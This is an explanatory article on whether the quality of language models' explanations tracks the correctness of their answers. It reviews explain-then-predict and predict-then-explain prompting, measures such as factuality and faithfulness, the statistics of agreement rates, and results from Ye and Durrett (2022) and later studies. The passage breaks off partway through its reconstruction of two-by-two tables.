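# Whether good explanations go with correct answers in language models prompted with worked reasoning

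## What it means for explanation quality to track accuracy

A large language model continues a piece of text, called a prompt, one word or part of a word at a time. A user writes a question in the prompt and reads the continuation as the answer. Often the continuation also contains an explanation, which is reasoning that leads up to the answer or justifies it afterwards. A reader who cannot check the answer may want to check the explanation instead, and trust the answer if the explanation looks sound. Whether that works depends on how closely good explanations and correct answers go together. Researchers have measured this relationship in several ways since 2022, and they have not always defined it the same way.

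### Prompts with explanations in them

Much of this work uses few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the new question in the model's input, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, defined the term this way and contrasted it with fine-tuning, where the examples do change the weights. The model tends to copy the format of the examples, so if each one includes an explanation written by a person as well as an answer, the model will usually write an explanation too. "Explanation" here means any text that a model writes to justify or work out its answer. Many papers call this a "rationale" or "chain of thought".

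Take an invented passage: "Carla is Ana's sister and works at the harbour. Dina is Bruno's sister and works at the hospital. Ana works at the bank." The question is whose sister works at the hospital. The explanation can come on either side of the answer:

- Explain-then-predict: "Dina works at the hospital and Dina is Bruno's sister, so the answer is Bruno."
- Predict-then-explain: "Bruno, because Dina works at the hospital and Dina is Bruno's sister."

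For a human reader the two differ in little but word order. For the model the difference is large, because each word it produces depends on the words before it and on nothing that comes later. With predict-then-explain, "Bruno" is already there before the first word of the explanation exists, so the generated explanation cannot have influenced the answer. (The explanations in the solved examples still can, since they stand earlier in the prompt.)

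Both orders are older than GPT-3. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and built a version for each order, PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. In ExplainThenPredict, the part of the system that chose the label received only the explanation, so it had to base the label on that. A prompted model still has the question in its input when it produces the answer, so an explanation written first can influence the answer but doesn't have to.

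### What "good" can mean

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) defines two measures of explanation quality. *Factuality* is whether the text given to the model supports the statements in the explanation. *Consistency* is whether a human reader judges that the answer follows from the explanation.

*Plausibility* is whether a human reader finds that the explanation justifies the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, state that a plausible explanation can accompany an incorrect answer. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, give an example from a set of commonsense questions. Asked where a man had stayed to relax, their model picked "couch" instead of the correct answer, "bed", and gave the reasonable explanation that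 a couch is an object made for humans to relax in.

*Faithfulness* is whether the explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Unlike the other qualities, it can't be graded by reading the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their view, human judgement measures plausibility. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating those tests as an open problem, since their results can vary across tasks and models.

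An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the rest. The question about the sisters gives a case for each:

| Explanation and answer | Factual | Consistent | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana works at the bank. The answer is Bruno." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Carla works at the hospital, and Carla is Ana's sister. The answer is Ana." | no | yes | no | no |
| "Medicine runs in Bruno's family. The answer is Bruno." | no | no | yes | no |
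| "Bruno's name comes up most often. The answer is Bruno." | no | no | no | yes |

For the last column, suppose that in the bottom row the model chose a name by counting mentions and miscounted (Ana comes up twice, Bruno once), while in the other rows the position of a name in the passage determined the answer. The plausibility column depends on the reader. Someone who has the passage will reject the claim about Carla, but someone who doesn't would find that explanation convincing. Only a fairly lenient reader will accept the remark about medicine. Three of the four answers are right.

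The explanation about Dina, by contrast, is factual, consistent and plausible. It could still be unfaithful if the model produced its answer because "Bruno" appears close to "hospital" in the passage.

Other papers use these words differently, so their results are easy to misread. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that work on reasoning traces most commonly defines "faithfulness" as logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, a definition that doesn't concern the model's inner workings. Their own scheme has four categories: groundedness (close to factuality as defined here), validity (the step contains no error), coherence (the earlier steps supply what the step needs) and utility (the step contributes to the correct answer).

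### Three questions under one name

The claim that explanation quality tracks accuracy can be about answers, about prompts or about models.

Applied to individual answers, the claim that explanation quality tracks accuracy means that, for a fixed model and prompt, well-explained answers are right more often than badly explained ones. A reader with a single answer needs to know whether this is true. It can be true even if the explanations are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" itself by highlighting random content words in its input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct outputs, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system decides anything.

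One version of the claim that explanation quality tracks accuracy concerns the explanations people write into a prompt's solved examples. To test it, an experimenter improves or damages those explanations and counts how many answers the model gets right. The test doesn't require reading what the model writes, so a rise in accuracy is no evidence that the model's own explanations have improved, or that its good explanations go with correct answers.

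Applied to models, the claim that explanation quality tracks accuracy means that more accurate models also explain better on average. This is not always true. In Camburu and colleagues' experiments, the PredictAndExplain network labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly. Among the correctly labelled pairs in a hand-graded sample, 34.68% of its explanations were correct. The best ExplainThenPredict network labelled fewer pairs correctly, 81.71%, but 64.27% of its explanations were correct by the same measure. The samples came from only 100 test pairs, but the gap is large.

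*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine fairly small open-weight models, using another language model to grade their reasoning on a rubric. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, two models with the same accuracy, 63.6%, differed by 16.5 points out of 100 in reasoning quality. Over six benchmarks, the most accurate model came seventh for reasoning. However, the two scores describe different samples of solutions. Accuracy is based on one solution per problem, while reasoning quality is based on the tenth of a larger pool in which the model's confidence was highest. The grading model was also given the correct answers, but this probably didn't create the gap, since it would be expected to bring quality and accuracy closer together.

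### The two-by-two table

For the question about answers, the raw material is a table with four cells. Each example goes into one of them, according to whether the explanation is good or bad and whether the answer is right or wrong. Here is an invented table for 100 answers:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation good | a = 50 | b = 20 | 70 |
| Explanation bad | c = 10 | d = 20 | 30 |
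| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This comparison requires labelling each explanation as good or not good, so when graders use a finer scale, someone must choose a cut-off. In Chen and colleagues' study, graders chose "no", "weak no", "weak yes" or "yes", scored from 1 to 4, and an explanation counted as plausible if its average score was above 2.5. A different cut-off would move examples between the rows and change every statistic below.

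The *agreement rate* is the share of examples on which "the explanation is good" and "the answer is correct" are both true or both false:

agreement rate = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = (50 + 20) / 100 = 70%

The chance of a correct answer given a good explanation is a / (a + b) = 50/70, or about 71%. Given a bad explanation, it is c / (c + d) = 10/30, or about 33%. These are the two numbers a reader can use directly. In this table, a good explanation raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% overall to 71%, but the answer is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

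The *phi coefficient* puts the strength of the link into one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the table above, phi is (1000 − 200) / √(70 × 30 × 60 × 40) = 800 / 2245, or about 0.36. Phi is 0 when explanation quality and correctness are unrelated and 1 when they match on every example. It can reach 1 only if the number of good explanations equals the number of right answers. With 70 good explanations and 60 right answers, phi can be at most 0.80.

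The 70% agreement rate in the worked table is ten points higher than a grader would get by calling every explanation good without reading any. That grader would put all 60 right answers in cell a and all 40 wrong ones in cell b, leaving the bottom row empty. The agreement rate would then be 60/100, exactly the model's accuracy, and phi would be undefined because of the empty row. Agreement equals accuracy for any model graded this way, because when every explanation counts as good, agreement just means that the answer is right. Ye and Durrett's e-SNLI results are close to this case. They judged 98.8% of explanations consistent, and the agreement rate was 62.0%, identical to the accuracy.

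Another baseline is a grader who picks 70 explanations at random and calls them good. This grader's ratings would agree with answer correctness on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of examples, on average.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, a careful grader's table might read a = 88, b = 3, c = 7, d = 2. The agreement rate is then 90%, *below* the lazy grader's 95%, so an agreement rate means very little unless the accuracy is reported with it. Explanation quality still tracks accuracy in this example, since answers with good explanations are right 97% of the time and the others 78% of the time, with a phi of about 0.25. But that result rests on nine bad explanations, and regrading one or two of them would change it.

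Explanation quality can track accuracy across one model's answers without tracking it across models. A model with a = 48, b = 2, c = 32 and d = 18 is right on 96% of its well-explained answers and 64% of its badly explained ones. Its phi is 0.40, slightly higher than in the first table. Yet it has more right answers than the model in that table (80 against 60) and fewer good explanations (50 against 70).

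### Why some link is built in

Good explanations and right answers are linked partly by definition. Suppose an explanation counts as good only if its statements are all true, bear on the question, and together entail the answer, meaning that the answer cannot be false if they are true. Then any answer with a good explanation is right. For example, "Dina works at the hospital" and "Dina is Bruno's sister" do not entail the answer "Ana". A grader who applied this standard perfectly would leave cell b (good explanation, wrong answer) empty for every model, so the empty cell would not be a finding about any of them.

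An explanation guarantees a correct answer only if it is both consistent and factual. A consistent explanation can support any answer if its premises are false, and a factual one can consist of true remarks about the bank that don't support the answer. Plausibility doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, though Chen and colleagues expected a link there too. They reasoned that a wrong answer is harder to justify because the explanation has to depart a little from common sense and still sound reasonable. This is a sensible guess about what models tend to write, but unlike the logical point, it needs testing.

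How much of the link between explanation quality and accuracy is built in also depends on the task. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict e-SNLI labels from the human-written explanations alone, without the sentence pairs, and it was right 96.83% of the time. They had asked their annotators for self-contained explanations, which helps, though an explanation like "A woman is a person" can still support entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, repeated the test with a larger model and got 97.67% on the same data. On commonsense questions with five answer choices, they got only 68.63%, rising to 80.84% when the model also received the question. Writing a correct explanation on e-SNLI therefore practically amounts to writing the label, which is much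 less true of the commonsense questions, so the same agreement rate would be less informative on e-SNLI.

Grading rules can add to the effect. Lee and Hockenmaier define "utility" in terms of the correct answer, so a quality score that includes it will tend to rise with accuracy. Camburu and colleagues graded PredictAndExplain's explanations only where the label was right, reasoning that the network would not produce a correct explanation for a wrong label. Chen and colleagues note the same practice in later studies and warn that it may overstate how good the explanations are. It also leaves out explanations for wrong answers, and without those nobody can calculate the link between explanation quality and accuracy.

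None of this constrains cell c, where the answer is right and the explanation is bad. A model can produce this combination just by guessing. Camburu and colleagues trained networks on only the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to work out the real reason for the label. One such network still labeled 66 of the first 100 test examples correctly, using word patterns that happen to go with particular labels. Another, trained to write explanations from the second sentence alone, scored 6.83 out of 100.

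## Early 2022: whether explanations in the prompt raise accuracy, and in which format

By May 2022, two papers had reported that models get more answers right if they write out intermediate steps first. The gains were largest on arithmetic and on tasks that resemble running a computer program. Ye and Durrett published a study that month testing whether the same holds for questions about a written passage.

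### Gains on arithmetic and program-like tasks

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called the written steps a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad first records that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The model then writes the answer, 86. Nye and colleagues reasoned that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which is too little for a long calculation. Writing the steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep the intermediate results.

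Many of the results in "Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" come from fine-tuning, but two come from prompting alone, using a model with 137 billion parameters. Adding worked steps to the four solved examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Adding them to three examples raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short synthetic Python programs from 11% to 26.5%. The 26.5% depends on a change to the scoring, because the model kept giving its result under the wrong variable name and would have scored roughly zero under the original rule.

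Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same with ordinary sentences and without fine-tuning. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight solved examples by hand, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, and compared them with examples that had answers only. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 17.9% with the answer-only examples and 56.9% with the reasoning included. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, an OpenAI model for code, from 19.7% to 63.1%. Smaller models generally gained little or lost accuracy. A 6.7-billion-parameter OpenAI model, for example, fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. There was also little room for improvement on easy problems, and PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both prompts on a set of one-step problems.

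Reasoning helped Google's LaMDA 137B on GSM8K problems only when the model wrote it before the answer. The model solved 14.3% of the problems with reasoning before the answer, 6.1% with reasoning after it, and 6.5% with no reasoning. Wei and colleagues note that explanations in other work typically follow the answer, and cite Lampinen and colleagues' *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022) as an example. In Wei and colleagues' tests, reasoning after the answer also helped little outside arithmetic. On questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, LaMDA scored 59.5% without reasoning, 63.0% with reasoning after the answer, and 85.8% with reasoning before it. The 3.5-point gain from reasoning after the answer was little more than the spread between runs.

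On GSM8K, the wording of the reasoning mattered less than its presence. Three of the paper's authors wrote separate explanations for the same examples, and LaMDA's accuracy was 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%. A terse version gave 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% without reasoning. Wording mattered more on other tasks. On a task that involved tracking whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one author's explanations and 71.4% with another's.

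The gains were smaller and less consistent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. PaLM 540B rose from 68.6% to 77.8% in Wei and colleagues' full results, though they give the higher figure as 75.6% in their running text. Codex rose from 67.1% to 73.2%, while text-davinci-002 fell from 65.9% to 65.4%.

### Three datasets of questions about a text

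Ye and Durrett suspected that reasoning about a given text might differ from arithmetic, and evaluated models on 250 test examples from each of three datasets.

**SYNTH** consists of artificial passages, each containing four pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence describes what one named person does with another, and the other sentence gives the second person's profession. The pairs cover all four combinations of two verbs and two professions. In one passage, Christopher agrees with a student, Tiffany agrees with a plumber, Mary hangs out with a student and James hangs out with a plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, and the explanation consists of the two sentences in her pair.

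Because of this symmetry, a model needs both the verb and the profession to answer reliably. If it used only the verb, it would have to guess between Mary and James, and if it used only the profession, between Christopher and Mary, so it would be right half the time.

ADVHOTPOT comes from an existing set of questions that require combining two paragraphs. Ye and Durrett kept the two paragraphs with the needed facts and added two adversarial ones, which imitate a true paragraph but have the wrong names and dates. In one example, the question is when the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press was born. One true paragraph names Keith Murdoch as the founder, and the other gives his birth year, 1885. The adversarial paragraphs describe other journalists who share Murdoch's middle name, Arthur, and were born in 1895 and 1896. Ye and Durrett wrote the explanations for the prompt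 by hand because the original supporting sentences were often too long or referred to things mentioned elsewhere.

They also made the test set hard on purpose by running a few-shot prompt on 1,000 questions, then drawing 125 that the model had answered correctly and 125 that it had got wrong. InstructGPT's accuracy on ADVHOTPOT is therefore close to 50% largely because of this selection, and doesn't measure how well the model handles such questions in general.

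**E-SNLI** is Camburu and colleagues' dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person in black trying to knock down the last bowling pin, and the second says the person is a girl. The label is "neither", because not every person is a girl. Explanations in E-SNLI tend to be general remarks that the passage doesn't contain, while those in the other two datasets mostly repeat facts from the passage.

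Ye and Durrett put about as many solved examples into the prompt as the models' length limits allowed: 16 for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next word. Because results vary with the examples in the prompt, they ran each test with five random draws of examples for InstructGPT and three for the other models.

### Accuracy by format

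Two of the four models, OPT-175B (from Meta) and the original GPT-3, were trained only to continue text. OpenAI had further trained the other two, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across draws in brackets.

| Model | Prompt | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | no explanations | 40.5 (2.8) | 49.7 (2.6) | 44.0 (3.8) |
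| | explain-then-predict | 29.6 (0.5) | 52.6 (6.5) | 39.3 (7.8) |
| | predict-then-explain | 40.2 (2.6) | 43.3 (4.5) | 43.4 (1.6) |
| GPT-3 | no explanations | 49.5 (0.6) | 49.1 (6.2) | 43.3 (5.7) |
| | explain-then-predict | 47.1 (2.8) | 54.1 (4.1) | 40.4 (4.5) |
| | predict-then-explain | 51.3 (1.8) | 48.7 (4.6) | 48.7 (2.4) |
| InstructGPT | no explanations | 54.8 (3.1) | 53.2 (2.3) | 56.8 (2.0) |
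| | explain-then-predict | 58.5 (2.1) | 58.2 (4.1) | 41.8 (2.5) |
| | predict-then-explain | 53.6 (1.0) | 51.5 (2.4) | 59.4 (1.0) |
| text-davinci-002 | no explanations | 72.0 (1.4) | 77.7 (3.2) | 69.1 (2.0) |
| | explain-then-predict | 86.9 (3.8) | 82.4 (5.1) | 75.6 (7.6) |
| | predict-then-explain | 81.1 (2.8) | 77.2 (4.8) | 69.4 (5.0) |

(In their running text, Ye and Durrett give InstructGPT's improvement on ADVHOTPOT as 56.8 to 59.4, but those figures belong to E-SNLI. Ye (2023), in *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, has the same figures as the table.)

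For the first three models, no format helps everywhere. Putting the explanation first raised their accuracy on ADVHOTPOT by 3 to 5 points and lowered it on E-SNLI. The most striking case is InstructGPT on E-SNLI, where accuracy was 56.8% without explanations, 41.8% with the explanation first, and 59.4% with the explanation last. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so putting the explanation first removed most of InstructGPT's advantage over chance.

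Ye and Durrett don't explain this drop. One possible reason is that an E-SNLI explanation nearly determines the label, so a model that begins with a poorly chosen explanation may then give the label that fits it. If this guess is right, a model that writes better explanations should show a smaller drop, and text-davinci-002 did do better on E-SNLI with the explanation first.

Text-davinci-002 is also an exception in that explain-then-predict was its best format on all three datasets. But only the gain on SYNTH, from 72.0% to 86.9%, is large compared with the variation between draws. The gain was 6.5 points on E-SNLI, with a standard deviation of 7.6 over three draws, and 4.7 points on ADVHOTPOT, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The last two gains may be real, but each is weak evidence on its own.

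On SYNTH, predict-then-explain raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 9.1 points. The model wrote its own explanations after its answers, so the gain must come from the explanations in the solved examples. Perhaps they made it clearer that the answer depends on two linked sentences. LaMDA got no such benefit on GSM8K, where a model still has to do the calculation itself after seeing how other problems were solved.

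Small changes to the explanations also affected accuracy. On SYNTH, Ye and Durrett swapped the order of the two sentences in each explanation, and accuracy dropped slightly. Ye later compared three E-SNLI prompts: one without explanations, one with explanations by crowdworkers, and one with reworded explanations for the same examples. Accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 81.0% across the three prompts.

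### Whether the task or the model made the difference

Ye and Durrett attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to the tasks. Nye and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found large gains on "program-like" tasks such as addition, whereas Ye and Durrett's datasets require reasoning grounded in a text. Ye and Durrett point out that Wei and colleagues also saw only a mild benefit on StrategyQA, which is closer to the text-based setting.

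The papers used different models as well, so comparing their headline results mixes two causes. However, text-davinci-002 appears in both Ye and Durrett and Wei and colleagues, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed and look at the tasks:

| Task | No explanations | Explanation first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic) | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| SYNTH | 72.0 | 86.9 | +14.9 |
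| Plausibility of sports sentences | 69.6 | 82.4 | +12.8 |
| E-SNLI | 69.1 | 75.6 | +6.5 |
| ADVHOTPOT | 77.7 | 82.4 | +4.7 |
| ASDiv (simpler arithmetic) | 70.3 | 71.3 | +1.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.9 | 65.4 | −0.5 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense (CSQA) | 79.5 | 73.5 | −6.0 |

The pattern loosely fits this account. The largest gain is on arithmetic, and SYNTH, in second place, is the most mechanical of the three text datasets. But one set of arithmetic problems is near the bottom, and judging sentences about sport, which is hardly program-like, is near the top. Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb may fit better. They expect the most benefit when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and accuracy without explanations improves little with model size. The ranking is only rough, because the prompts and the number of examples differ between the two papers, and a low starting accuracy leaves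 more room to improve.

The model matters about as much as the task. On SYNTH, putting the explanation before the answer lowered OPT-175B's accuracy by 10.9 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 14.9. Similarly, in arithmetic, the same kind of prompt tripled PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K but lowered the scores of much smaller models. Even at the time, then, the 2022 results did not justify concluding that textual reasoning doesn't benefit from explanations, and Ye and Durrett didn't claim this. They reported that text-davinci-002 benefited substantially, but noted that OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT, and declined to draw scientific conclusions from it.

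Later work partly supports the task-based account. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), whose authors include Ye and Durrett, found that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Adding solved examples to the prompt barely changed which datasets benefited. The one exception was a task of assigning people to teams, where the authors think the examples clarified a complicated final step.

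### Whether worked examples still help

In 2022, solved examples were a way to get a model to write out its reasoning. Kojima and colleagues soon showed, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), that adding "Let's think step by step" could do this in a zero-shot prompt, which is one with no solved examples. They also found signs that models used examples mostly as a guide to the format of the answer. Worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense quiz helped considerably with multiple-choice algebra questions, but much less with arithmetic questions that called for a number. In both cases, the instruction worked better than the mismatched examples.

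Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples add anything for newer models when the prompt already asks for step-by-step reasoning. They ran open-weight models, including the Qwen2.5 series from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt also asked the model to put its final answer in a box.

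On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt did better than the prompts with examples once Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number. The examples had seemed to help because the usual scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, and without examples the models often wrote other text after the boxed answer. The examples had mainly taught the models to put the answer last. Even examples whose question and reasoning consisted only of placeholders gave some of this benefit, as long as they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is".

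With the scoring corrected, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data. The stronger models mostly scored no higher than with the zero-shot prompt, and varying the number of examples produced only a few improvements, of around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max) worked better than the traditional ones but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Weaker and older models such as LLaMA3.2-1B and LLaMA2-7B still gained significantly from examples, which is consistent with the 2022 findings on arithmetic. The researchers suspect that newer models have seen so much worked reasoning in training that a few more examples add nothing.

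They also conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without examples, but only about half of its mistakes were the same. It got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, another 92 only without examples and another 91 only with them. The examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences could come from any change to a prompt, but a model whose answers change isn't simply ignoring its input.

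Examples can even lower accuracy. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K without examples and at most 74.1% with human-written solutions from the dataset. A Qwen model fell from 88.6% to at most 83.4%. These losses are much larger than most that Cheng and colleagues describe. The models probably copy the short style of the human solutions, which is worse than their own. Cheng and colleagues suspected something similar in a model from Mistral, Mathstral's developer. Many developers still use such examples for their official benchmark scores, so some published scores may understate what the models can do.

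In 2022, explanations in the prompt helped most with arithmetic, which is now where models need them least. Examples can still help on other tasks. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares prompts with no examples and with four examples on text classification, using macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives every category equal weight. The examples typically improved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 1 to 3%. With step-by-step reasoning, its score for sorting news articles by topic rose from 86.69 to 88.06. Its gains were nearer 4% on more subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where examples can show what the annotators counted as sarcastic. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although on one dataset its score fell by 4.27% when it answered without reasoning.

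Current models can also learn a lot from examples that contain no explanations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which the model completes a pattern by naming one of several fruits, each standing for a point in a network. The researchers told the models not to give explanations and turned their hidden reasoning off or set it to low. With 32 solved examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, and stronger models generally gained substantially from examples. The instruction to "complete the pattern" doesn't reveal the rule, so the model has to find it in the examples. Strong models can do without examples on GSM8K, probably because each problem already contains everything needed to solve it.

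## 2022: people grade the explanations and compare them with the answers

In 2022, several groups of researchers graded small samples of models' explanations. Ye and Durrett's study is the most useful of these because its published percentages are enough to fill in a two-by-two table of explanation quality against answer correctness.

### Reading LaMDA's worked solutions

Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA 137B's solutions to GSM8K problems, 50 with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. Almost all the right answers came with sound reasoning. The model reached two of them by coincidence according to the main text, but one according to the appendix. The appendix also lists five solutions with minor imperfections, such as an irrelevant remark or an incomplete equation.

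A stricter grader might have failed some of those five. In one problem, guests take some of 40 pieces of pie and leave 14, and the model has to find how many they took. It correctly answered 26, but its explanation swapped the two numbers, saying that the guests ate 14 pieces and that 26 were left. Another solution contains the equation "60 - 1/3 = 40". If all five counted as faulty, the total would be six or seven out of 50.

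Of the explanations for wrong answers, 46% were close to correct. In 8%, the only fault was a miscalculation, such as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300. Another 16% had a wrong number in an equation, and 22% left out one step. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting.

The two samples were the same size, so they don't show how often a reader would meet a nearly correct explanation. The published percentages imply that, at LaMDA's accuracy of about 14%, 1,000 problems would produce about 140 right answers with sound reasoning and about 390 wrong answers whose reasoning is one small fix away from correct. A reader who missed every small slip would accept all 530 or so, of which only about 26% would be right, while a reader who caught every slip would accept almost nothing but right answers. On this evidence, how much a reader learns from an explanation depends heavily on how carefully they check it.

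Newer models write much longer reasoning, and a wrong answer can come with a lot of correct work. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examines models similar to OpenAI's o1, which try several approaches, or "thoughts", before answering. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. The thoughts were judged by language models that had been given the expected answer. In a check, these judges misclassified about 18% of incorrect examples, so in responses with many thoughts, they probably counted some incorrect ones as correct.

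### How Ye and Durrett graded explanations

Ye and Durrett used a program to grade the explanations on SYNTH. The generated explanations follow a fixed pattern, such as "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". They counted an explanation as factual if both statements appeared word for word in the passage. They counted it as consistent if it used the verb and profession from the question, connected its two statements through the same person, and supported the name given as the answer.

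On ADVHOTPOT, the authors themselves read InstructGPT's answers and explanations for all 250 test questions. They also judged by hand whether each answer was right, since an automatic comparison would reject "United States" where the dataset has "US". More than one author graded the factuality of 100 of the explanations written before the answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If about 80% of those explanations were factual, as in the full set, a kappa of 0.85 means the graders agreed on about 95 of the 100.

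The grading on E-SNLI covered only consistency, and only when the model answered before explaining. Many E-SNLI explanations rely on general knowledge that can't be confirmed from the sentence pair. For example, one sentence describes a woman and a man sword fighting, and the other says that two people have been in a sword fight and both are dead. The model answered "False", which matches the dataset's label, "because it is impossible for two people to sword fight and both be dead". This explanation supports the answer, but the two sentences don't establish whether it is true.

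One ADVHOTPOT case shows the difference between the two grades. The question asks how many chapters the most famous manga by the artist Yōko Shōji has. The passage gives 24 for that manga and 64 for a different title in an adversarial paragraph. InstructGPT named the right manga but claimed that it has 64 chapters, and answered 64. The explanation is consistent because the answer follows from it, but it isn't factual because the passage gives a different number for that manga.

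The other question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but answered Atzerodt. This explanation is factual but inconsistent with the answer. A grader who checked only the facts would call it good, even though the answer is wrong.

### The published grades

The table gives Ye and Durrett's results as percentages. The last two columns show how often each grade agreed with the correctness of the answer.

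| Model and dataset | Order | Right | Factual | Consistent | Agreement, factuality | Agreement, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| | answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 57.2 |
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT | explanation first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| | answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 67.2 |
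| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | answer first | 62.0 | – | 98.8 | – | 62.0 |
| OPT-175B, SYNTH | explanation first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 | 58.8 |
| | answer first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | explanation first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 61.2 |
| | answer first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 | 58.0 |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 84.8 |
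| | answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 82.8 |

Ye and Durrett conclude that the models' explanations are usually consistent but less often factual, and that factuality is generally the better sign of a correct answer. The lack of factuality concerns them because a fluent explanation can persuade a user to accept a wrong answer.

In these figures, models with more factual explanations were not always more accurate. With the explanation first, OPT-175B had the lowest accuracy of the four models on SYNTH but the second-highest factuality. With the answer first, factuality fell from 64.0% for OPT-175B to 52.4% for GPT-3 and 51.6% for InstructGPT, while accuracy rose. The fourth model, text-davinci-002, was best on both measures.

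### Rebuilding the two-by-two tables

A little algebra on the published figures gives the counts behind each agreement rate. With the cells labelled as before (a good and right, b good and wrong, c bad and right, d bad and wrong):

- right answers = a + c
- good explanations = a + b
- agreements = a + d

Adding the three lines gives 3a + b + c + d, which is the total number of examples plus 2a. Therefore:

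a = (right answers + good explanations + agreements − total) / 2

For InstructGPT on ADVHOTPOT with the explanation first, 62.0%, 79.6% and 80.0% of 250 are 155, 199 and 200. This gives a = (155 + 199 + 200 − 250) / 2 = 152, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation factual | 152 | 47 | 199 |
| Explanation nonfactual | 3 | 48 | 51 |
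| Total | 155 | 95 | 250 |

An answer was right 76% of the time after a factual explanation (152 of 199) and 6% of the time after a nonfactual one (3 of 51). The phi coefficient is about 0.59.

The same method gives the other tables for factuality:

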